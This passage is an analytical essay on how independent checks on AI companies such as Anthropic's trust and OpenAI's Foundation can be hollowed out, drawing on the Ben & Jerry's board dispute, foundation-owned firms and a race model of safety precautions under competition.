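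Anthropic's trust cannot directly stop the company from using a model internally. Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Before the listing, the trust was entitled to notice of some actions. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, so a model that stayed at Anthropic would not trigger the rule. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board, even on whether to release a dangerous model.

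This problem affects the power to choose directors less than it affects a veto over releases. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation can replace directors over what their company does with an unreleased model, just as they can over a product. But they would have to know about it, and customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot examine a model that only the company's staff can use.

A company that finds a model too dangerous to sell should not sell it, and a conscientious safety committee would insist on that, so not every unreleased model is an attempt to escape oversight. It would be suspicious, though, if a company withheld a model from the public for safety reasons while giving it more and more freedom inside the company. The committee's record would show that it had blocked a release, even though the riskier decision to expand the model's freedom was made without the committee.

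### DeepMind's promised independence

The check proposed at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, was never set up, so it had no chance to weaken. The founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure inside Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their proposals was a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told staff about the decision that spring. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

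DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused to sell without a binding structure. Afterwards they needed Google's money. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt. Google could reasonably ask why it should pay for a laboratory it did not control. This does not show that Google intended to deceive anyone, and both sides may have negotiated in good faith until the cost became clear.

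A score based on who could overrule Google would be close to zero both before and after 2021, so it would show no hollowing. But the prospect of independence may have affected people's decisions. A researcher who joined DeepMind in 2016 because they expected it to become independent, for example, relied on independence that did not exist. The same caution applies to any AI company that plans to add a strong check later, once it has the money or the technology is more dangerous, because by then its founders may be less able to insist on it.

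### Telling capture from agreement

An independent board and a captured one can cast the same votes, so outsiders need other evidence that would differ between the two.

Recorded refusals are the most obvious example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent board rejects or changes one in ten safety proposals, and a captured board one in a hundred. If an observer starts out thinking both kinds of board equally likely, and the board approves every proposal without changes, the chance that it is captured is only 57% after three proposals but about 95% after 30. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore strong evidence of capture only once it is long, and the observer has to know how many proposals there were to judge it.

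Managers may never propose plans that a strict board would reject, so a useful record would also include plans they withdrew or changed after the board asked questions, and would show whether the managers objected. Such a record would make Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested stronger evidence.

The closest Anthropic's trust could come to a refusal would be appointing a director the founders opposed or removing one they wanted to keep. It has not publicly done either. The trust could also provide some evidence of its independence without a conflict, by publishing how it found its candidates and whether the company had suggested them.

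**Independent staff** are easier to observe. As of October 2026, Anthropic's trustees included the heads of two other organizations and a Harvard professor, so most of them have little time to investigate an AI company. They could hire a few researchers whom Anthropic could not fire and give them access to its evaluations and employees. OpenAI's Foundation could do the same for Kolter's committee. A board that went years without such staff would have trouble knowing when to disagree with the company, though hiring them would not prove that the board was independent.

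When a board publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether it considered the difficult questions. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees consist mostly of biography and praise, including praise from Daniela Amodei, whom the trust is supposed to help oversee. It would be more informative to explain why a seat had stayed empty, or who on the trust could now assess a technical safety claim. Boards can't publish details that would help attackers or competitors, but they can usually say what they decided, what evidence they saw and whether anyone dissented.

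Outside evaluators can also help if they report directly to the checking body. If METR sent its findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as well as to managers, and committee members could call METR's researchers with questions, the committee would depend less on which employees felt safe enough to speak.

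## What happened to similar checks in other industries

The present arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show how such checks usually end, but some companies in other industries have had similar checks for much longer. The closest parallel is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors lost a public fight with the company's owner in 2022 and were all gone from the board by early 2026.

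### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. Two classes of stock let them keep control after the company sold shares to the public. They used the company to promote causes such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Van den Hoek (2025) recounts in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private. Unilever offered $43.60, and the directors accepted in April 2000.

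The sale ended the founders' control, but the directors had insisted that any buyer accept an independent board to look after the social mission. Unilever filled two of the new board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of the nine. Unilever was the sole shareholder, but it had promised by contract to elect whomever the independent directors named.

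Unilever appointed the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's and ran the company's finances and operations. The board looked after the social mission, the "essential integrity" of the brand and the company's charitable giving. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in a way that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

Both sides could therefore claim authority over some of the same decisions. A license to sell ice cream abroad is a business contract, which was Unilever's responsibility, but it is also a use of the brand name, which the board could veto. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement allowed the social mission to evolve but gave no guidance on resolving conflicts over it.

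For two decades they managed without any. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, but Unilever dropped the plan after the board objected that it would devastate the local economy. Closing a factory is an operational decision, so the board apparently won on a matter that the contract gave to Unilever. But this account comes from the board's own court filings, and keeping one plant open was cheap for a company as large as Unilever.

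Van den Hoek describes these years as collegial, with both sides willing to compromise. Fried and Reiter describe frequent tension and say the directors sometimes considered suing. Both accounts could be accurate, since the contract was so vague that neither side could be sure of winning in court.

### The decision on Israel

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not easily stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

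The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had opposed this wording and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license, but now he owned the business.

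The directors sued, and Unilever settled in December 2022. It agreed to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, in a later amendment, to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. In March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In November 2024 the directors sued again, over the payments and over four social media statements about Israel that they said Unilever had blocked. Unilever denied their claims.

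### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

Fried and Reiter claim that the dispute cost Unilever far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Their main evidence is that Unilever's market value, then about $150 billion, fell by almost $10 billion, or about 6%, in July 2021. But the news article they cite for the fall appeared three days after the announcement, and its headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices, which had hurt the outlook for Unilever's profit margins.

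Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall the dispute caused. If it caused a tenth, the loss was about $900 million. Ben & Jerry's now has revenue of more than $1 billion a year, so it would no longer be clear that the directors had cost Unilever more than the brand was worth.

The other losses look small next to Unilever's value. At least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock, less than 0.1% of the company. Unilever doesn't lose that amount when a fund sells, because another investor buys the shares. The settlement payments total at least $25 million over ten years. Unilever also faced lawsuits in two countries, and it said in 2025 that it or Ben & Jerry's was still on the anti-boycott lists of at least nine states.

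Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. They cite a headline attributing it to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz and the "GSK debacle", a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to his retirement. The directors clearly harmed Unilever, but probably by much less than $10 billion.

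### How the board lost its members

In March 2024 Unilever announced that it would spin off its ice cream business, which began trading as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever wanted, at least in part, to get away from the directors. This is plausible, but trouble with one brand seems a weak reason to also part with Magnum, Breyers and Wall's. Fried and Reiter add that the directors can never hurt Unilever again. This is nearly right, but Unilever kept a stake of just under 20% in Magnum, according to Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*.

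The spin-off left the board's powers in place, but Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws as it took over. A new nine-year term limit counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the other three independent directors resigned rather than sign. Six of the eight directors had left, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and the remaining two were company appointees.

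Under the 2000 rules, independent directors chose their own successors, but none were left to do so, and in August 2026 the company itself announced three new ones. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen considers the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they follow the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in civil rights, free speech, economic equity, and environmental and social justice. They don't sound like people chosen to keep the brand quiet, but outsiders will learn more by seeing whether they ever refuse Magnum something it wants.

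A few days before that announcement, a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the old directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. So the directors had formal powers that they could not enforce in court on the company's behalf. OpenAI's mission is better protected in this respect, because two attorneys general can sue.

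In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board, and steering about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the counterclaims an attempt to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinians, and said Unilever executives had earlier dismissed some of the same allegations as slander. No court has decided who is right. If Magnum is right, a board that answers to nobody can be misused by its own chair as well as captured by the company.

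The main steps involve all three forms of hollowing:

| Date | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The chief executive adds a promise that the board opposed | Bypass |
| June 2022 | Unilever transfers the Israeli business to Zinger | Bypass |
| By November 2024 | Unilever blocks statements on social media, according to the directors | Bypass, if true |
| June 2025 | Unilever stops funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | Bypass, if the board still had a right to direct the money |
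| December 2025 | Unilever completes the spin-off of its ice cream business | None by itself |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Magnum adds a term limit and a code of conduct, and all the independent directors leave | Amendment |
| August 2026 | The company selects three new independent directors | Possibly capture |

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's funding is hard to classify because the 2000 agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, and Unilever said the trustees were resisting an audit. *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Magnum said in July 2026 it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. The foundation now says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, but Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization".

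*The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the brand's sales still grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026. The brand still campaigns on issues such as support for refugees in Britain. *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Cohen accuses Magnum of stopping the brand from criticizing President Trump. Magnum replies that Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice". Even if Magnum is right, the campaigns now depend largely on managers it can replace. Ben & Jerry's is therefore a clear case of hollowing, because the business is growing while the people who could overrule its owner are gone.

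### Was it the directors' fault?

Fried and Reiter blame the directors, who in their view caused "double trouble" by harming investors and defeating their own mission. They argue that Israel had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which its articles of incorporation describe as "nonpartisan". In the 2000 deal, Ben & Jerry's had even promised reasonable efforts to help Unilever do business there. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

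The articles give the directors a better case than this suggests. Van den Hoek quotes a fuller version of the mission statement, which aims to eliminate injustice in "international communities" and to support nonviolent ways of achieving peace. The agreement also allowed the mission to evolve, as long as it stayed consistent with the company's past. The directors' interest in justice abroad therefore had a basis in the company's mission, though a boycott in such a bitter conflict may still have been unwise.

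The directors failed in their main aim, since Zinger can now sell the ice cream for as long as he likes. But he received only the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name, not the English one, and the directors won money for Palestinian farmers. The result was poor, but not quite the opposite of everything they wanted. They also deserve credit for what they achieved before 2021, perhaps including the plant in Waterbury.

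Van den Hoek puts more of the blame on the decision to sell the company in 2000. In her account, Unilever at first affirmed the board's right to decide on the social mission, then reversed itself in June 2022. Once the founders had given up ownership, the mission depended on contracts that were hard to enforce. In 2025 she made an exception for the directors' right to choose their successors, which she judged "surprisingly resilient", but Magnum emptied the board within a year.

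That supports her general argument more than her exception. The directors owned no shares, so they could not vote as shareholders to block a change to the bylaws. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each hold a special class of stock with protections against amendment, which would make the same maneuver harder. If Castel eventually rules that the new eligibility rules were illegal, the contract will look stronger, but by then the old directors will have been off the board for a long time.

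### Companies controlled by foundations

The check at Ben & Jerry's was hollowed out, but one company may not be typical. Foundations and trusts have controlled many other large businesses, some for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and a similar foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. In the United States, a trust that supports a school has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and chooses every director. All three companies have public shareholders, who cannot outvote the foundation or trust.

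Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. They found that the foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. If control by people whom investors cannot remove were itself a serious handicap, these companies should fail sooner than others. Their longer survival is strong evidence against the simplest elimination argument, in which competition removes any company whose controllers are not mainly interested in their own profit.

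Part of the difference may come from which companies founders give to foundations. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies reach the age of 40, and that the founders of five of those 20 then hand them to foundations. All five foundation-owned companies have lasted 40 years, compared with 15 of the other 95, but foundation ownership didn't cause that difference because it began after the 40 years had passed. A fair test would count only the years after the transfer and compare each company with others that were equally old and successful at that point.

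Fried and Reiter raise a different objection, that these foundations seldom have to choose between mission and profit. The Hershey trustees' duty is to keep money flowing to the school, so they would violate it by appointing directors who gave up profit for other goals. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives are to support research, hospital work and social causes, and that support depends on the company's dividends. The fourth is to give the company a stable basis, which the foundation achieves mostly by keeping control. In the terms of the earlier model, the check costs the company almost nothing, so competitors without one gain little advantage.

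This objection is mostly right, but alignment is not perfect even at Hershey. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake, which would have made the trust's investments safer and more varied. Pennsylvania's attorney general, concerned for the town where the company is based, went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees gave it up. Fried and Reiter themselves acknowledge that the trust's control imposes some costs on other investors.

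Other companies have missions that could cost more, but they avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. Patagonia, the clothing company, belongs to a trust and a nonprofit that funds environmental work. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no voting rights, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes. Neither structure would suit an AI developer that has to raise billions of dollars from investors.

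The comparison with Novo Nordisk fits OpenAI better than it fits Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and will have more to give away if profits rise, whereas Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits. The Foundation's stake may help OpenAI's check survive by making conflict with investors rarer, but it also gives the Foundation a reason not to block profitable products.

### Dropping benefit corporation status

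Public benefit corporations (PBCs) are more common than companies with guardians, but they are a weaker parallel. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, and in 2020 Delaware lowered the vote required from two thirds to an ordinary majority. When xAI dropped the status in 2024, it changed its rules and stayed in business, so this was closer to amendment than to elimination.

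We would learn little about companies with guardians even from a complete count of companies that dropped this status, because the count would include some whose status had never changed a decision and miss others that kept it while ignoring the public.

### How far the parallels go

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only known companies whose guardians openly overruled the people running the business, and in both the check was hollowed out from within. Two cases are very little evidence that this is the usual route. If hollowing out and losing in the market were equally common, two cases would both be hollowing out a quarter of the time.

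The record is probably also biased toward cases of hollowing out. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI survived and were famous, so journalists and law professors wrote about them. A start-up that had guardians but ran out of money in its third year would have attracted much less attention, and Fried and Reiter might never have heard of it.

The prediction that guardians are dangerous has the same problem. If we start with no idea how often such arrangements fail and then see two failures in three companies, any failure rate from about 19% to 93% is still plausible. The three cases also aren't independent, since Anthropic created its trust after the trouble at Ben & Jerry's had begun and may have learned from it.

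Unilever could defeat the directors of Ben & Jerry's because it owned the company and controlled its contracts, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave. Ben & Jerry's is therefore a poor guide to what a staff revolt can do. We also can't infer from the two quiet decades before its crisis how long a check would last at a company whose products change every few months.

The legal weaknesses carry over better to AI companies because they depend little on what a company sells. The Ben & Jerry's directors shared power over licensing with Unilever, under a contract that did not settle whose decision came first. They could not sue on the company's behalf, the owner could change who was eligible to serve, and once they had all left, nobody had an undisputed right to replace them. Lawyers could look for these weaknesses in the documents of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's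 trust before there is a dispute.

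## How competition causes hollowing, and what each safeguard costs

Lawyers can repair weak documents, but a company under heavy pressure from rivals may not want strong ones. Fierce competition could therefore weaken checks at many companies while causing very few to fail, and a count of failures alone would miss that harm. Companies fail slowly because they first have to use up their cash and their investors' patience. Rule changes can be faster. OpenAI changed its legal structure in about a year, and managers can revise a safety policy in a week. A company that can change its own rules will usually do so long before it fails, unless the people who control the rules would rather let it fail.

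### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out how rivalry affects caution. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
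- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a mediocre team can win by being careless. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then settle on the same level of precautions:

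> *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

To see why, suppose one team cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the point where these two effects balance.

With more rivals, a team has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning expects the risk it adds to matter only one time in five, while being slightly faster helps it as much as before. When capability matters less, the teams are closer together, so a small cut in safety is more likely to put one of them ahead.

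If five teams, with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, all start with full precautions (*s* = 1), a team that cuts *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 21%. The expected gain is 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the team benefits from the cut. The other four have the same incentive, and all five keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60%.

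| Precautions chosen (*e* = 0.5) | µ = 1 | µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Three teams | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Five teams | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each of the five teams still has a 20% chance of winning, and none has dropped out. If a check at each company was supposed to keep *s* at 1, every check has failed. Splitting the change into selection and hollowing would attribute all of it to hollowing, even though competition caused the whole decline.

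If one team's check holds, that team stays at full precautions while the other four stay at 0.4. It then wins only if its capability exceeds that of the best other team by more than 0.6, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 59.9%. Directors who cared only about preventing a disaster would see almost no reason to keep full precautions, and might sincerely vote to loosen the rules.

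Real companies know a good deal about each other's models. In the version of the race where teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 0.5, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least 0.5, and takes none if it has no lead. Anthropic's reported decision to stop pausing dangerous work once a rival has released a comparable model follows much the same logic.

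Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With five teams, the risk is 60% if no team knows any team's capability, 67% if every team knows all of them, and 72% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams also increases the danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

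The model isn't based on data, and it leaves out customers who might prefer a careful company. It also can't show that elimination is rare, because no team in it can go bankrupt. But it does show that competition can ruin everyone's precautions without eliminating any competitor.

### Is amoral drift inevitable?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is similarly pessimistic, concluding that the drift toward profit "may still be inevitable" despite the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes the drift to superstakeholders, the equity-paid staff and suppliers who can cripple a company by leaving.

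The chapter considers whether a company could pay its staff in cash by borrowing from lenders who share its mission. One kind of bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would carry low interest but convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, shrinking everyone else's stake. Staff and suppliers who pushed the company away from its mission would then lose money if they succeeded. Such lenders would be hard to find, because few people will lend for the sake of a mission on the scale an AI company needs.

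The best evidence against the claim that hollowing is inevitable is what happened at OpenAI after the chapter appeared. Two attorneys general, who held no shares in the company, stopped it from ending the nonprofit's control. Investors still got rid of the profit cap, so the checks on OpenAI did weaken, but much less than the company had planned.

This reply narrows the claim more than it refutes it. The chapter ends with a warning to citizens not to leave serious threats from AI to private arrangements. Drift may still be inevitable where everyone with power over a company also gains from its profits. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which has the attorneys general, they have no public official to back them up.

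Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more optimistic answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which scarce staff push companies toward safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

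If Amodei is right, the bargaining power that defeated OpenAI's board can also promote safety. But he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in being believed. He concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. The practices that spread this way may not include checks on founders. By June 2026, neither of the two start-ups founded by OpenAI's departing leaders had adopted anything like Anthropic's trust.

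ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects that pressure to deliver profits after the stock market listing will test the company's commitment. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a more specific test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. That test would be hard for Anthropic to pass because Google has the right to tie funding to revenue targets.

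### The entrenchment dilemma

Founders who expect drift might try to make their check almost impossible to amend. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them, as at OpenAI, and "partly insulated" if a supermajority of investors can, as under Anthropic's failsafe. Partly insulated guardians are more likely to do too little.

Fried and Reiter think this matters least when the danger is greatest. They doubt that a supermajority would strongly oppose the trust's directors if humanity were at risk, and even if it did, shareholders might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This assumes that shareholders would recognize the danger. Before a disaster, a dangerous model mostly looks like a very profitable one, and people who stand to gain from it can easily persuade themselves that the warnings are exaggerated.

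Full insulation makes other losses more likely. Staff who dislike a decision and cannot change the rules may leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. Investors may refuse to invest, or may make their money conditional on a new structure, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Customers may move to less constrained rivals. An entrenched rule also protects successors whom nobody can identify yet. Fried and Reiter point out that in 2000 nobody would have imagined that the successors of Ben & Jerry's first directors would fight their parent company, Unilever, over Israel.

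The table illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. A check survives only if nobody hollows it out and the company doesn't lose out in the market, and the table treats these two risks as independent.

| Amending the check is | Chance of hollowing | Company loses out: strong competition | Check survives | Company loses out: rivals under the same rules | Check survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
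| Easy | 60% | 5% | 38% | 2% | 39% |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 20% | 56% | 6% | 66% |
| Very hard | 10% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 81% |

The moderately hard rule does best under strong competition, but the very hard rule does best if rivals have to follow the same safety rules. Laws that bind every company would therefore make strong internal checks less of a competitive disadvantage, so laws and internal checks complement each other.

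Founders will probably choose an easier rule than the public would want. If the company loses in the market, they and their investors bear most of the loss, whereas the public suffers much of the harm from hollowing. In a summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter predict that any future company with guardians will copy Anthropic's kill switch.

### Comparing the safeguards

A high amendment threshold protects a check only from being amended away. Unilever could not remove the directors of Ben & Jerry's, so it bypassed them by transferring the Israeli business without their consent. Other safeguards protect against bypass and capture, and they have different drawbacks.

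| Safeguard | Guards against | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher amendment threshold | Amendment | Deters investors; protects bad trustees as well as good ones | Anthropic's rose to 85% in 2025, and investors still bought $81 billion of shares a year later, though the listing may have changed the rule |
| Outside official's veto | Amendment, including by a sale | Delay; the official may lack the will, staff or political strength to act | OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control |
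| Publishing the trust agreement | Hidden weaknesses and unnoticed amendment | Small, unless the terms are embarrassing | Outsiders could judge Anthropic's thresholds only after obtaining its charter |
| Outsiders' right to enforce it | Bypass and capture | Lawsuits from rivals and cranks | Ben & Jerry's directors could not sue on the company's behalf |
| Independent staff and information | Bypass and capture | Money, and a risk of leaks | OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter |
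| Employee votes | Capture by managers or investors | Employees own shares and may side with managers | Discouraging: 97% of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board |
| Rules binding all companies | Elimination, and hollowing under market pressure | Hard to pass; a mistake affects everyone | The race model, and Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone |

Publication is probably the safeguard whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. In October 2026, loops noted that the trust had no duty to file its agreement publicly. Yet the doubts AI Lab Watch had raised about the trust eased once the site's author could read the charter, so secrecy had mostly hurt Anthropic's own case.

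The race model's warning about information doesn't apply here, since rivals can't learn anything from a trust agreement about how good a company's models are. It applies more to evaluators' reports, which could reveal who is ahead. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by publishing their safety findings and keeping capability measurements confidential.

Publication achieves little if no reader can act on it. *Amoral Drift* explains that whoever creates a purpose trust must name an enforcer, or a court will appoint one. Anthropic could have named an enforcer with no shares, such as a university or a retired judge, in addition to itself and its stockholders. A short list of enforcers would prevent most nuisance suits, including those from competitors.

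Anthropic has gone furthest on independent information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had started work by November. Their access could help the trust more than raising the amendment threshold by another few points, if the trustees hear from them directly. But the commitment is voluntary, so the company could end it if the findings became inconvenient.

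Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The letter from OpenAI's staff suggests that employees would side with managers in such votes, but colleagues could see who had not signed it. A secret ballot would remove that pressure from colleagues, but not the effect of a vote on the value of employees' shares.

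### Matching the safeguard to the route

In the five-team race, a law requiring full precautions from everyone would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to zero. Each team would still win 20% of the time, and the average value of the outcome to each team would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. A team that took full precautions alone would lower its own average to about 0.20. So all five should want the law, even though none would take full precautions alone.

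Anthropic divides its own plan roughly this way. It accepts evaluators without waiting for anyone else, because they need not slow it down much. Amodei wants limits on the pace of progress to be coordinated first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Some of the coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support. His second essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace progress.

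A leading company has a selfish reason to want such a law, since slowing everyone down preserves its lead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. But the race model also gives a respectable reason to want the law, and outsiders can judge it by what it requires.

In the model, a law keeps the risk far below 60% even if, as critics usually object, it misses a developer, such as one in China. If the law binds four of the five teams, the fifth cuts its precautions only to about 0.85, because its rivals cannot respond and a small cut is enough to get ahead. The overall risk is then about 5%. If the fifth team hated losing as much as a disaster, it would cut to about 0.6, and the risk would be about 23%. A real law would also have to deal with companies that are bound by it but cheat or move abroad.

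Common rules are the right response to elimination, and entrenchment can make elimination worse. If a company is losing customers because of its check, raising the threshold for amending its charter to 95% keeps the check in place, so the company continues to lose customers and ends up in the position of the team with a 0.2% chance of winning.

But common rules do little about hollowing that has personal rather than competitive causes. A law on testing would not have made Altman tell his directors about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and it would not stop a chief executive from filling a board with friends. Laws also mainly cover dangers that legislators foresaw. For other dangers, someone inside the company has to be able to stop a decision, which requires protected seats and reliable information.

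Preventing hollowing under market pressure calls for both kinds of safeguard. The attorneys general could stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control, but not investors from funding a rival that no charity had ever controlled. If that rival were legally required to meet the same safety standards, investors would have less to gain by switching, and OpenAI would have a weaker excuse for asking to change its agreement with the states.

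Anthropic cites its rivals as the reason it won't slow down alone. A law that slowed both Anthropic and its rivals would test that excuse. If Anthropic's founders still tried to weaken the trust, competition could hardly be the main cause, and the trust would need stronger protection from the founders.
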